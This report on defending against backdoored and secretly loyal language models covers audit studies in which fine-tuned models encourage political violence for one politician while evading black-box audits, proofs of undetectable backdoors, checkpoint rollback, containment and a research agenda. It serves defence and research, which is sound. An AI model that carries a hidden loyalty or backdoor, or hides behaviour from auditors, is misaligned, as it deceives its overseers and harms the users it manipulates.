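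Adapting a model can also activate a backdoor that earlier tests missed. In *BadBone*, Yang, Wen and colleagues (2026) backdoored image classifiers that users adapt by adding a learned border of pixels to each picture, without changing the weights. The backdoor stayed dormant until the model received both such a border and the trigger. In one test, it then worked 98.66% of the time. Six existing defences, including trigger inversion, were largely ineffective against it.

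The attacker in this case supplies the whole model and needs data similar to the victim's, so the result provides little evidence about poisoned web pages. It also doesn't show that the same method works on language models. But it is another reason for developers to test every product built on a base model, not only the base model.

### Auditing for a secret loyalty

Trigger inversion is poorly suited to detecting a secret loyalty, because there may be no fixed trigger or reply to find. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model would judge for itself when an action might help its principal, the person or organisation it serves. However, there are far fewer plausible principals than possible triggers, so testers can check whether a model treats each plausible government, company or leader unusually well.

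*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) tested a limited form of this. Lamerton and Roger fine-tuned Qwen models with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters to encourage extreme acts, such as political violence, that would help one particular politician. The models were supposed to do this only when a user already held certain extreme views. In new conversations that met the conditions, each model did so about 70% of the time. When the conversation concerned a different politician, each did so at most once in 100 conversations.

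The audits used five fixed methods, including asking the model directly and writing the start of its answer for it. Each method produced 30 answers per model at each level of auditor knowledge. Auditors found nothing when they knew only that the model might have a hidden objective, or a secret loyalty, even when they were told which circumstances activated it. When they knew which politician the model was loyal to but not the circumstances, the best method exposed the loyalty in 17% of answers.

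Lamerton and Roger describe detection as low even then, which seems to undersell the result, because an auditor can ask more than once. If each attempt has an independent 17% chance of success, 20 attempts have about a 97% chance of exposing the loyalty. The true figure would be lower because real attempts resemble each other. The untrained models produced no such answers in these tests. Asking about 200 plausible principals would cost a frontier developer very little.

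Such a search might still fail against a slightly different attack. When Lamerton and Roger added ordinary conversations until the poisoned examples made up between 3% and 12.5% of the training data, the loyalty activated in 56–65% of suitable conversations. But when auditors knew which politician was involved, each of their methods exposed the loyalty in at most one of 30 answers, and usually in none.

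A developer could next test every combination of principal and circumstances. Lamerton and Roger call this kind of search computationally prohibitive, but false alarms look like the bigger obstacle. The list of circumstances has no natural end. Even a search limited to 100 sets of circumstances and 200 principals, with 20 audits of each pair, would take 400,000 audits. At a hypothetical $5 each, these would cost $2 million, or 1% of the cost of a $200 million training run. A 1% false-positive rate would wrongly flag 200 of the 20,000 pairs. Petri, an automated auditing agent, also got loyal-looking answers in 70% of its audits of the smallest untrained model when it knew both the politician and the circumstances.

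Reading the training data worked better than questioning the model. A language model rated 100 random training conversations for how worrying they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the three with the highest rating was. These counts are tiny. The poisoned conversations also openly encouraged violence, so a subtler attack could easily evade this check more often.

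Lamerton and Roger tested no white-box methods, although they cite work in which linear probes detected simpler backdoors. They also cite an exercise in which auditors who studied a model's internals recovered its hidden objective, while direct questioning failed. White-box tests are probably more promising, but a loyalty that depends on the model's judgment may look different internally from a password-triggered backdoor.

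*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some political questions. This is evidence that favouritism can reach a real product, but behaviour that observers can see is much easier to detect than a loyalty designed to evade audits.

### A proof that some backdoors are undetectable

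Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are impossible to detect with any feasible amount of computation. Their first construction hides a signature check inside a classifier. If part of the input contains a valid signature, the classifier gives the attacker's answer, and otherwise it behaves normally. The attacker holds the signing key and can adjust an input to pass the check, while testers without the key would have to forge a signature to trigger the backdoor.

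Guessing won't help them. If a random input has a one in 2¹²⁸ chance of passing, someone who tries a billion inputs a second for a century has a chance of about

(3.2 × 10¹⁸) / (3.4 × 10³⁸) ≈ 10⁻²⁰

This result covers testers who can only query the model, and somebody who reads its internals might notice the signature check. Goldwasser and colleagues gave a second construction that remains undetectable even to testers who can read all the weights. They proved this only for a few simple kinds of network, in which the training program picks many of the weights at random. The attacker replaces those random numbers with chosen ones that look just as random.

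The proof also assumes that the attacker controls the training process, which someone who only posts poisoned web pages does not. Nobody has proved that ordinary training on poisoned text produces such a backdoor in a large language model. An auditor who fixed the random seeds beforehand and replayed the run would also discover that the attacker had used different random numbers. So the theorem rules out a test that finds every possible backdoor, but tests could still find the likely ones. It also gives auditors more reason to check the training process as well as the finished model.

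### Containing the damage and keeping the evidence

If an audit finds hidden behaviour, the developer should first limit what the model can do. Engineers can roll back the public service to an earlier approved version and revoke the suspect version's signed manifest. They should also stop using the model internally to write code, label data or review other models. These uses are easier to overlook because customers don't see them. An earlier version built on the same base model may have the same backdoor, so it should run with fewer permissions until somebody has tested it.

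Operators could match their response to the strength of the evidence, because taking a service offline over one alarming answer would be expensive and most alarms will turn out to be false. One unexplained result might justify removing the model's access to training systems, while a trigger that works repeatedly would justify withdrawing the model.

Before repairing anything, investigators need copies of the weights, system prompts, filters, training data and access logs, along with the prompts that exposed the behaviour. They should disconnect suspect servers from the network before switching them off, because flipped bits or altered software may exist only in memory. An administrator who had no part in the training should keep the copies in write-once storage.

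### Month nine of a twelve-month run

Banerjee gives the example of an attacker who compromises a model in month nine of a twelve-month training run. If the developer knows the trigger and has kept the checkpoints, finding the date of the compromise is quite easy. Testers try the trigger on a checkpoint from the middle of the run, then repeat the test in the earlier or later half, depending on the result. With 1,000 checkpoints, this takes about ten tests. They may have to post-train each checkpoint before testing it, since an unfinished base model doesn't behave like an assistant and a backdoor may stay dormant until someone adapts the model.

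Checkpoints saved before the first one that responds to the trigger may also be affected, because the model may already have trained on some of the poisoned documents. The developer should use the data logs to find when the first poisoned document entered training and go back to a checkpoint from before that.

If the trigger is unknown, checkpoints from soon after the attack may be easier to audit than the finished model, partly because a new backdoor can also activate on inputs that lack the trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained a 7-billion-parameter model to give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. It learned to do this reliably within 900 training samples, but after about 1,000 it also gave the reply to 21% of inputs without the phrase. By 16,000 samples, this had fallen to 1%. Twenty ordinary prompts would have about a 99% chance of exposing the backdoor at the earlier point and an 18% chance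 at the later one.

This was a single fine-tuning experiment, and a backdoor planted during pre-training may develop differently. But there are other reasons to look at earlier checkpoints. A less capable model is probably worse at recognising a test and hiding its behaviour. Testers can also compare checkpoints from before and after a suspicious date, which gives them a clean reference model they would otherwise lack.

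#### What a rollback costs

If the run costs $200 million and spending is even, each month costs about $17 million. A developer who discovers the attack at the end of month nine and returns to the end of month eight has to repeat one month. One who discovers it after month twelve has to repeat four months, which costs about $67 million and delays the release.

Repeating those months of training with the same inputs would reintroduce the backdoor, so investigators have to find out how it got in before anyone restarts the run. If they can't, even retraining from scratch may produce a backdoored model.

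If the developer knows the source and can remove it, but doesn't know the date of the first poisoned document, it has to decide how far back to go. The probabilities in the last column below are invented.

| Return to the end of | Cost of repeating the rest | Chance that the attack began earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Month 8 | $67 million | 30% |
| Month 6 | $100 million | 10% |
| Month 3 | $150 million | 2% |
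| The start | $200 million | 0% |

Going back to month six instead of month eight costs another $33 million and lowers the risk by 20 percentage points. That is worth it if a surviving backdoor would do more than about $167 million of damage:

$33.3 million / 0.20 ≈ $167 million

By the same calculation, going back to month three makes sense only if the damage would exceed $625 million, and restarting only if it would exceed $2.5 billion. A developer might reasonably choose month six for a customer-service model and a full restart for one that will help build its successors. Better logs reduce the cost of retraining by narrowing the range of possible dates of the compromise.

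### Repairing the model instead

Repairing a compromised model through further training costs far less than repeating months of a run, but the evidence that it works is poor. Reese and colleagues call complete removal of a backdoor an unsolved problem, even when the defender has found it. They describe earlier experiments in which backdoors in language models survived fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training on adversarial examples. Training on adversarial examples sometimes taught the model to recognise its trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

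Results on image classifiers were better. In one TrojAI test, a method that corrects a model's activations as it runs reduced the attack's success rate to 7% and kept about 96–98% of normal accuracy. Removing some of the weights instead left the attack working 24% of the time and cut the clean models' accuracy to 51%. But the correction method learned from many backdoored classifiers, so it has the same problem at frontier scale as the detectors. A 7% attack success rate would also be far too high for a model with important permissions.

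Repair might be acceptable as a stopgap for a model with no access to tools and little influence. Otherwise, retraining from a trusted checkpoint seems safer. Passing tests is only weak evidence that a repaired model is safe, because the tests probably cover only the trigger investigators already know about.

Work by Goldwasser and colleagues may eventually provide a better answer. Reese and colleagues credit it with showing that treating a model could be practical even where perfect detection is out of reach. A developer could then apply the treatment to every model as a precaution, without first deciding which ones are compromised.

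### Models that learned from the suspect

A compromised model may have influenced other models long before anyone noticed the compromise. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a loyalty can pass to a model's successors only through a few channels, such as their training data, weights, system prompts and reward systems. Investigators can trace each channel through the developer's records. They should also look for changes that the suspect model made to training code or filters, and for reward scores it gave to other models.

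Investigators should first check models that share the suspect's base and learned from its answers, because subliminal learning works best between related models. Phantom Transfer showed that such models may be compromised even if their training data looks clean. This kind of transfer depends on the share of poisoned samples, so a new base model that took 0.1% of its text from the suspect is probably at little risk from it. But 0.1% of a 100-trillion-token corpus is 100 billion tokens, far more than the 250 or so documents that a simple backdoor might need.

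The developer could remove all of the suspect model's output and retrain every model that used it, but after a year of heavy use this might mean retraining almost everything. Starting with the models that could most affect later ones is more realistic. Any AI reviewer that helps the investigators should not have learned from the suspect model.

### Leaving copies with outside auditors

Detection methods may improve within a few years, so a model that passes today's tests might fail later ones. An outside body could keep a copy of the model to retest, which would also protect the evidence from an executive who wanted to delete it. Even if the company had retired the model by then, discovering a compromise would show which of the model's successors needed checking.

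The drawback is that each copy is another chance to steal the model. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-parameter model takes up about 2 terabytes, which fits on one ordinary drive. If each outside copy has an independent 1% chance of theft per year, two copies kept for five years have a total risk of

1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 9.6%

The true risk may be higher, because an auditor is unlikely to have a frontier developer's security budget.

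Much of the benefit doesn't require handing over usable weights. On release day, the company could give several outside bodies hashes of the weights and training records. Auditors who examine the model years later at the company's secure site could then use the hashes to check whether they have received the original. Hashes don't help if the company has deleted the files, so one outside body could also keep an encrypted copy offline. The key could be split among that body, the company and a third party using secret sharing, so that any two of the three could recover it but a thief who took the drive couldn't read the files.

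An encrypted copy still becomes vulnerable when someone decrypts it to examine it. The auditors need accelerators to run the model, and those machines need protection for as long as the weights are valuable. An old model is usually worth less to a thief, so delaying the examination lowers the risk of theft, but it also gives an undiscovered loyalty more time to spread.

Current methods cannot show that a frontier language model is free of backdoors or secret loyalties. Black-box audits cannot reliably find a narrow loyalty unless the auditors know whom the model serves, and the TrojAI results do not show that white-box detectors work on frontier-size models. No method can guarantee that further training has removed a backdoor completely. If investigators know neither the trigger nor how the backdoor got in, they cannot prove that any checkpoint is safe to return to, or that a model trained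 on the suspect model's output is clean.

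## A research programme: projects, measures and order

Eight projects could fill many of the gaps that current methods leave. The designs are this report's own except where the text names a source. The cost estimates are also this report's own and assume $2.50 per accelerator-hour and $300,000 per person-year.

| Project | Question | Test bed | Measure | Cost | Result that would end it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
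| Planted markers | How many harmless planted documents does it take to affect the finished assistant? | 16 open models, trained from scratch and fully post-trained | Share of markers that still work after each stage | $0.8 million | No marker survives, even with 5,000 documents |
| Filters at equal strictness | Which filter catches the most poison if all discard the same share of harmless text? | 10 million harmless documents and a private collection of poison | Share caught at three false alarms per million | $0.4 million | No filter beats chance on disguised poison |
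| Replay across machines | Can a different number or make of accelerators reproduce a large segment exactly? | 1,024 accelerators for two weeks | Share of matching hashes; slowdown | $1.5 million | Exact results at under 5% slowdown, or nothing exact at under 50% |
| Independent rebuilding | How much of a training stack can two teams rebuild identically? | The 11,508 packages of a typical stack | Share of matching hashes; hours per repair | $2.4 million | Only closed software still fails to match |
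| Attested serving | Does attestation hold if attackers can open the server? | Four confidential-computing servers in a laboratory | Days and money needed to forge a statement or alter an answer | $3 million | A cheap attack that no vendor will fix |
| Sabotage or fault | Can investigators tell planted faults from natural ones? | 256 accelerators for three months | Correct verdicts in 100 cases | $2 million | Fewer than 60 correct, which guessing could explain |
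| Number of insiders | How many cooperating employees does it take to alter a model unnoticed? | A replica pipeline with the developer's real approval rules | Success rate of groups of one, two and three | $1.5 million | Lone insiders succeed more than half the time |
| Earlier checkpoints | Do auditors find more if they can examine earlier checkpoints? | 120 small models, each audited twice | Extra compromised models found | $1.5 million | No measurable gain |

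Together they would cost about $13 million, or 6.5% of a $200 million training run, and take about 30 person-years.

The filter project needs so many harmless documents because a filter is useful only if its false-positive rate is very low. At three false alarms per million documents, a test on 10 million would produce about 30 false alarms, enough to measure the rate to within about a third. Having a commercial model read them at $1 per million tokens would cost about $10,000 per filter. If every filter fails on disguised poison, researchers should try comparing whole datasets instead of judging single documents.

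The cost of the rebuilding project depends mostly on how many packages fail to match at first. If 30% fail and each takes four hours to fix, the repairs take about 13,800 hours, or nearly eight person-years. Once only closed-source software is left, the money would be better spent negotiating with vendors for access to their source code.

Natural faults would occur too slowly for the fault project. A cluster of 16,384 accelerators has about one failure every three hours. At that rate, 256 accelerators would have one about every eight days, and collecting 50 would take more than a year. The team could instead borrow cards that failed in other clusters and mix them with healthy cards in which it has planted faults. The investigators shouldn't know which cards have planted faults, or how many of each kind there are.

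In the insider project, staff volunteers would try to make a harmless change, with 20 attempts for each group size. Even if none of the 20 succeeds, the true success rate could be as high as 14%. The organisers should spread the attempts over several months and tell only a couple of managers, because reviewers who know about a test will read more carefully. If lone insiders usually succeed, testing larger groups is pointless until the developer fixes its approval rules.

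Attested serving is the project most likely to produce discouraging results, because vendors' threat models leave out physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues see promise in Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design in which the accelerator, rather than the main processor, controls access to its own memory. A laboratory with access to a prototype of such a design should attack it alongside the commercial servers.

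### How many planted documents survive?

The marker project has two parts because how many documents get past the filters is a separate question from how many are needed to affect the model.

The first part measures filtering. Researchers add harmless documents to a private copy of a raw web crawl, run the usual extraction and filtering programs, and count the documents that are left. They shouldn't post the documents on the public web, where other developers would collect them. Graf and colleagues found that 5.5% of extracted comments passed their filters. To measure a rate *p* near that figure to within half a percentage point, the researchers need

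*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / 0.005² ≈ 8,000 documents

for each type of text. This part takes hardly any computing.

The second part measures learning. Each marker pairs an invented phrase with a harmless reply, such as a particular nursery rhyme. The researchers insert the documents after filtering, so they know exactly how many the model trains on. They can test many markers in one model if each has its own phrase. A sensible design would use ten markers at each of four doses (50, 250, 1,000 and 5,000 documents), plus ten control phrases that appear nowhere in the training data. If the model also gives odd replies to the control phrases, it has learned to respond oddly to strange phrases in general, and the other results are weaker evidence that it learned the specific markers. Training a couple of extra models with only one marker each would show whether the markers interfere with one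 another.

All 40 markers add up to 63,000 documents. At 1,000 tokens each, that is about 0.05% of the 140 billion tokens used to train a 7-billion-parameter model at 20 tokens per parameter.

The number of models matters more than the number of markers, because markers in the same model share the luck of one training run. If *m* markers at one dose share a model and the correlation between their results is *ρ*, then *k* models give an effective sample of

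*n* = *km* / (1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*)

With eight models, ten markers and an assumed *ρ* of 0.1, the effective sample size is about 42, and a survival rate near 50% would have a margin of error of 15 percentage points. Doubling the markers would narrow the margin to 13 points, while doubling the models would narrow it to 11.

Training a model takes roughly 6 × parameters × tokens operations. An accelerator that sustains 400 trillion operations a second would need about 4,100 hours to train one 7-billion-parameter model, at a cost of about $10,000. Eight such models would cost about $82,000, and eight models with 1 billion parameters would add less than $2,000. Most of the budget would go on salaries.

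The researchers then post-train all 16 models with a published recipe, such as Olmo 3's, and test every marker after each stage. A marker counts as working if the model gives the planted reply to at least 50 of 100 prompts that contain the phrase, and to at most one of 100 prompts that contain a similar phrase. Comparing the two model sizes would show whether the required number of documents still does not depend on size after post-training, as Souly and colleagues found in their experiments before post-training.

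If no marker survives at the highest dose in the larger models, that would be reason enough to stop and spend the money on protecting post-training data instead, although the true survival rate could still be about 7%. If nearly all the 250-document markers survive at both sizes, developers can use that number to decide how good their filters have to be, at least against simple backdoors. A nursery rhyme is much easier to teach than a disposition to write insecure code, so survival of the rhymes wouldn't show that complex behaviour survives too.

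Researchers could use the same marker models to test a proposal from Tom Davidson's research note on data poisoning for Forethought. He suggests that defenders plant several passwords of their own in a suspect model, train them all out, and see whether an unknown password disappears with them. Researchers could train out ten known markers and check how many of the other 30 still work.

### Do earlier checkpoints help auditors?

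Lamerton and Roger varied auditors' knowledge across five levels but let them examine only the finished model. The checkpoint project would vary which checkpoints auditors can examine. A developer would want to know how much access to earlier checkpoints helps auditors before paying to store and guard those checkpoints.

Researchers would train 120 copies of an open 7-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens each and save 20 checkpoints per copy. Sixty copies would contain hidden behaviour, planted at a random point in training: 20 with a simple trigger phrase, 20 with a trigger that depends on the topic, and 20 with a loyalty to a fictional company. The other 60 would be clean. Training would cost under $10,000 in total, and the checkpoints would take up about 34 terabytes.

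Two teams would audit each copy separately, one with only the finished model and the other with the earlier checkpoints too. Both would get two days and the same computing budget, so that the second team couldn't do better simply by asking more questions. The organisers would assign teams at random and wouldn't tell them how many copies were compromised.

Using each copy twice reduces the number needed. If *d* is the share of compromised copies on which the two teams disagree and *e* is the difference between their success rates, then an 80% chance of detecting the difference requires about

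*n* = (1.96√*d* + 0.84√(*d* − *e*²))² / *e*²

Suppose checkpoints raise the success rate from 20% to 40%. If 25% of the compromised copies are found only with checkpoints and 5% are found only without them, *d* is 0.3, *e* is 0.2 and *n* is about 57. Comparing two separate groups would take about 79 copies in each.

The clean copies matter just as much, because a team with 21 versions of a model has more chances to see something odd and raise a false alarm. If a team wrongly flags three of the 60 clean copies, its true false-positive rate is probably between 1% and 14%. That range is too wide to judge any method conclusively, but it would show whether the extra finds come with many false alarms.

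The project needs 240 audits. With two people per team, these take 960 person-days, or a little over four person-years. Automated auditors would be far cheaper and could repeat the experiment on thousands of copies, but researchers should first check that they find roughly what human auditors find.

If the teams do equally well and disagree on a fifth of the compromised copies, the result would rule out a gain of more than about 11 percentage points. Developers would still need some checkpoints to work out when an attack happened, but they would have less reason to keep thousands of them for auditors.

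### What to do first

Measures that need no research should come first. Signed manifests, packages pinned by hash, expiring credentials and two-person approval are available now, and a developer could adopt most of them within months. Davidson's note gives a good reason to start there. He suspects that frontier companies audit their models but don't reliably prevent somebody from swapping a deployed model for another. If he is right, an attacker may not need to poison any data, and better poison detection would do little to protect users.

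Records come next, including the raw crawl, batch hashes, random seeds, some checkpoints and the approval logs. A developer that writes a better filter in 2028 can't apply it to a 2026 training set that nobody kept. Davidson notes that if research shows defenders can win only by recording all training data, companies may need to start building the systems to do so well before the danger arrives.

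Putting records first seems right for a company whose next training run starts in a week, since it would lose the records of that run by waiting. Otherwise it is better to set up the basic controls first, even if that delays record-keeping by a few weeks, because a log that an intruder can rewrite is poor evidence.

Open research comes third because it may not produce results and some of it depends on the records. Of the eight projects, the markers and filters should go first because they are cheap and their results would show how strict the other defences have to be. Replay and rebuilding are mostly engineering trials and could run at the same time. The insider project should wait until the approval rules it is meant to test are in force.

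Hardware doesn't fit this order. Thiergart and colleagues warn that security features in accelerators take years to develop, and that a customer has to approach the chip maker while it is still designing the architecture. Secure buildings also take years. A developer that wants these features or buildings by the end of the decade should start asking for them now, even though the research on what to ask for is unfinished.

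### The published agendas

Banerjee and Aarne propose that US advanced research agencies such as DARPA and IARPA recruit three programme managers. One would work on detecting subverted models, one on the security of AI infrastructure, and one on getting useful work from models that nobody fully trusts. The detection programme would build on TrojAI and set attackers against defenders. It would look for mechanisms inside a model that exist only if somebody has planted a backdoor, and for ways to train out undiscovered backdoors. The description of the infrastructure programme is much vaguer and just refers readers to the report's list of defences, so this programme has most to gain from concrete designs for replay, rebuilding and hardware tests.

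Davidson sorts research by how well a company protects itself. In Plan A, the company prevents swaps, audits its models and keeps tamper-proof records of all training data. Plan B leaves out the records, and Plan C has only the audits. He would put about 55% of additional machine-learning research effort into Plan B, 40% into Plan A and 5% into Plan C. He favours Plan B mainly because it is urgent, since companies may not have good records if very capable AI arrives within a few years. He regards Plan B as a stopgap, and Plan C as a security problem that machine-learning research can't solve. His percentages are therefore a poor guide to a developer's whole security budget, much of which should go on preventing swaps so that the company isn't left with Plan C.

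His method repeats two steps. First, the defenders' techniques stay fixed while the attackers get more and more help until they succeed. Then the attackers' strategy stays fixed while the defenders improve. If the defenders still can't reliably win, they get extra advantages, such as secret filters, until they do. This is a good way to find out which security measures matter, because each round shows what the defenders needed to win. But the defenders may learn to beat only one team of attackers, so a new team should join from time to time.

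Forethought's *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* summarises five research directions from a paper by Kwon and colleagues: building test models with different kinds of loyalty, measuring existing defences against them, finding out which attacks are practical, checking whether backdoors survive the training that produces safety classifiers, and looking for ways to detect and remove a loyalty afterwards. The test models would range from those with a fixed trigger and a fixed action to those that decide when and how to help their principal. This range matters because most existing results are for the simplest models in it.

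All three agendas focus on data and models, and the marker, filter and checkpoint projects would fit into any of them. Banerjee and Aarne also call for research on repeatable training runs, but none of the agendas includes a way to measure physical attacks on servers, sabotage disguised as faults, or how much of the software a developer can rebuild. Hardware and systems engineers work on those problems, and they may not read machine-learning agendas. In April 2026 the US National Academies held a meeting to set research priorities for AI security. Its programme, *Securing AI Systems* (2026), has sessions on threat models, classical security and agents, but none specifically on tampering during training.

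### Red-team exercises

Banerjee and Aarne also want the US government to pay teams to attack frontier developers. They base the proposal on Eligible Receiver 97, an exercise in which a National Security Agency team used only public tools and off-the-shelf equipment to show how weak US military networks and infrastructure were. The results helped lead to the creation of what later became US Cyber Command.

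The exercise would have two halves, because few teams are expert in both. Intelligence-agency teams would try to break into training data, clusters and development systems. Private security companies would assume that the break-in had succeeded and try to sabotage or subvert a model. They would work on replica pipelines and isolated clusters, because a successful attack could ruin a real run. They would start with full access and knowledge of the defences, then lose these advantages round by round, to find the weakest set of defences that still stops the attack.

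The programme would begin with one or two volunteer companies and add two or three in the second year. By the third year, it could become compulsory for developers that hold large federal contracts or count as critical infrastructure.

Splitting the exercise makes it easier to staff but doesn't test whether the access gained in the first half is enough for the attack in the second. The first team might gain write access to one folder for three days, while the second team's attack needs a month's access to the whole dataset. Both halves would count as successes for the attackers, although the complete attack would have failed. Giving the second team exactly the access the first obtained, in at least some rounds, would fix this.

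*Preventing AI Sleeper Agents*, Miyazono's essay for the Institute for Progress, proposes a bigger and faster programme. A new AI Security Office would spend $250 million on a pilot, including 14 contracts of $10 million each for attacking and defending teams and three of $15 million each for secure clusters and prototype data centres. The office would award the contracts by day 60, and the attacking teams would demonstrate harmless data poisoning on released models by day 180.

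The 180-day timetable looks too short for pre-training attacks. If a team starts on day 60, developers would have four months to collect its text, train a model on it, then post-train and release that model. In that time, the team might poison post-training data or get a chatbot to repeat text it finds through web search, though the latter isn't poisoning. Banerjee and Aarne are more cautious and acknowledge that they don't know how to test pre-training attacks realistically. The marker project partly addresses this problem by covering the whole process on models cheap enough to discard.

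### People and money

Chaver estimates that about 120 people have done significant work on securing AI infrastructure against the most serious risks, equivalent to 40–60 working full time. If the 30–50 people she counts as working on data provenance and sabotage spend a similar share of their time on it, they are equivalent to roughly 10–25 full-time workers. The eight projects need 30 person-years of work, which would occupy all of these people for more than a year. Skilled people therefore look scarcer than money, especially as the projects would cost about a twentieth of Miyazono's pilot.

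Adding more of the usual researchers wouldn't solve this. Chaver finds the greatest need for people who can write standards, people who know machine-learning hardware and systems, and experienced security engineers from frontier developers, large cloud companies or national security. She says policy organisations propose solutions, but there is often no technical organisation to turn them into working products. Banerjee and Aarne suggest part-time posts for programme managers, an office near San Francisco, and 6–12-month secondments from AI companies. Secondments seem especially useful for replay and insider tests, because outsiders know little about how frontier developers run their clusters or approve changes.

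### Standards and information sharing

The draft SL5 standard is the most advanced attempt to write requirements for frontier developers. Version 0.1 came out in March 2026. It covers measures that take years to prepare, so that by 2028 or 2029 a developer could reach SL5, the highest of RAND's security levels, within six months of deciding to. The draft adds to SP 800-53, a general catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and takes its hardware supply-chain rules from NIST's SP 800-161.

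The draft lists integrity among its aims and requires signed code on any system that handles protected weights, and two people to authorise critical operations. Outside data must stay in an isolated area until it passes automated screening and human review. Thiergart and colleagues admit that nobody can reliably detect hostile content from a sophisticated attacker.

The human review can cover only a sample of the corpus. A 100-trillion-token corpus is about 75 trillion words. Someone reading 250 words a minute for 230 working days a year gets through about 28 million, so reading all of it would take around 2.7 million person-years. A later version should say how large the sample must be and what reviewers should do if they find poisoned data in it.

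NIST's general guidance is therefore already in use, but levels specific to AI integrity have only been proposed. Banerjee and Aarne ask NIST to write voluntary standards at three levels, matching RAND's SL3 to SL5, and to cover integrity and secrecy in one document so that companies don't face competing rules. The document would include data provenance, model versions, access controls, insider monitoring, and checks on deployed weights and prompts. It would also include proof that a developer trained a model to follow a particular specification. Nobody can currently provide that proof, so developers couldn't meet a standard that required it.

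A useful standard would set limits that an auditor can test. The values below illustrate what it would have to specify, and the first few projects could help replace them with better ones.

| Requirement | SL3 | SL4 | SL5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperating insiders the controls must withstand | One | Two | Three |
| Longest time a swapped model may run unnoticed | One day | One hour | One minute |
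| Training software that two teams rebuild | The developer's own code | All open-source code that can reach the weights | All code that can reach the weights |
| Training segments replayed | None | 1%, on the same kind of hardware | 1%, half of them on different hardware |
| Poison the filters must catch | 90% of a secret test set | 99% | 99%, from two independent filters |
| How long records last | Two years | As long as any successor is in use | The same, with a copy outside the company |

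Each filter test also needs a fixed false-positive rate. No one could meet the requirements in the SL5 column today, mainly because software is closed and replay on different hardware is difficult. Banerjee and Aarne would also postpone their top level until the technology matures.

#### Who tells whom about an attack

A developer that finds poisoned web pages or a compromised data vendor should be able to warn its competitors quickly. The US government's AI Action Plan called for an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC), led by the Department of Homeland Security, to serve critical infrastructure that uses AI. Banerjee and Aarne want the centre to include the companies that develop frontier models, the cloud companies that host them, and the intelligence agencies. They also want explicit protection from competition law, because existing exemptions may not cover sharing details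 about attacks such as data poisoning.

A different body already has that name. AI-ISAC's *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announces a centre run by an association of information-sharing organisations. Former Homeland Security officials spoke at its launch, but the announcement doesn't name any frontier developer as a member or the department as the centre's leader.

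The closest federal body is Gold Eagle, which the White House announced in July 2026. *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) reports that Gold Eagle is a joint project of the Treasury, Homeland Security and the Pentagon, and that the White House wouldn't name the participating companies. Reuters' *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says* describes its members as leading AI developers and providers of essential services.

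According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle coordinates the discovery, checking and repair of software flaws that AI models find. That could help a developer patch its training software sooner, but poisoned datasets and disloyal contractors are different problems that no vendor can patch. Since Gold Eagle already brings developers and security agencies together, adding reports of tampering to its work might be quicker than setting up a new centre.

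MeriTalk's *House Democrats Reintroduce Bill to Create CISA AI Security Task Force* describes a bill that would create another body, a task force inside the US cybersecurity agency, CISA. The task force would review federal work on AI security, advise on threats and brief Congress twice a year. CISA would have a year after enactment to set it up, so it wouldn't help soon.

Sharing also depends on the records developers keep. If one company circulates the addresses and hashes of 250 poisoned pages, another can search its own training data for them within hours, provided it kept a list of what it used.

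### Objections

#### Test models could teach attackers

Researchers who build models with hidden loyalties learn how to build them better, and publishing the details could help an attacker. But defenders need such models to measure how well a detector works. Most of the eight projects avoid the most serious risks by using harmless behaviour, such as nursery rhymes and loyalty to a fictional company.

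The more dangerous result of this research is knowledge of what gets past a filter. Researchers could publish each filter's catch rate but withhold the documents it missed. For loyalties planted in models, they could let outside teams test detectors on a secure server, as TrojAI did, without releasing the models or training recipe. Withholding them makes it harder for others to check whether the planted behaviour resembles a realistic attack, so a few independent reviewers should see the recipe.

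#### Developers won't pay for it

Banerjee and Aarne doubt that the market alone will fund the research. The projects are cheap compared with a frontier training run, but applying their results costs more than the projects do. The 25 reviewers needed to check AI agents' most sensitive changes would cost about $7.5 million a year, and repeatable training at a 2% slowdown adds about $4 million to a $200 million run.

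A developer can probably afford those sums. Delay may be a stronger objection, since a company that falls two weeks behind a competitor may also lose customers. This is a reason to apply the same requirements to all frontier developers, perhaps through government contracts, and to start with the measures that cause the least delay. The draft SL5 standard would cut a developer's most sensitive network off from the internet completely, and few companies are likely to accept that until they believe a state is trying to break in.

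#### Replicas aren't the real thing

Banerjee and Aarne aren't sure replicas are realistic enough. A replica pipeline is likely to be smaller and better documented than the real one, with less tired staff. It won't contain the forgotten accounts or temporary exceptions that a real intruder would use. A good result on a replica should count for less than a bad one, because a defence that fails under these easier conditions will probably fail in production too.

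Developers need a replica only for the steps that might damage a model, and can test the others on the real system. They could send marked documents through the production filters and then remove them before training, or put a harmless altered file in a real checkpoint store and time how long it takes somebody to notice.

#### Buying from several developers

Banerjee and Aarne mention a simpler protection for governments, which is to buy models from several developers and have them check each other's work. If each of three models had an independent 5% chance of being compromised, all three would be compromised only

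0.05³ = 0.0125%

of the time. But frontier developers train on much of the same web text, hire some of the same data vendors and install the same packages. If there is even a 1% chance that one attack reaches all three, the true figure is at least 1%, or 80 times higher.

Buying three models also makes it more likely that at least one is compromised:

1 − 0.95³ ≈ 14.3%

The effect of buying models from three suppliers instead of one depends on how the buyer uses them. If the models must all agree before anything happens, one compromised model can do little except cause delays. If each works alone in a different department, the buyer has roughly tripled its chance of having a compromised model. Using several suppliers is worthwhile for decisions where models can check each other, but it doesn't replace securing each supplier, and it doesn't protect a developer whose own model is helping to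 build the next one.
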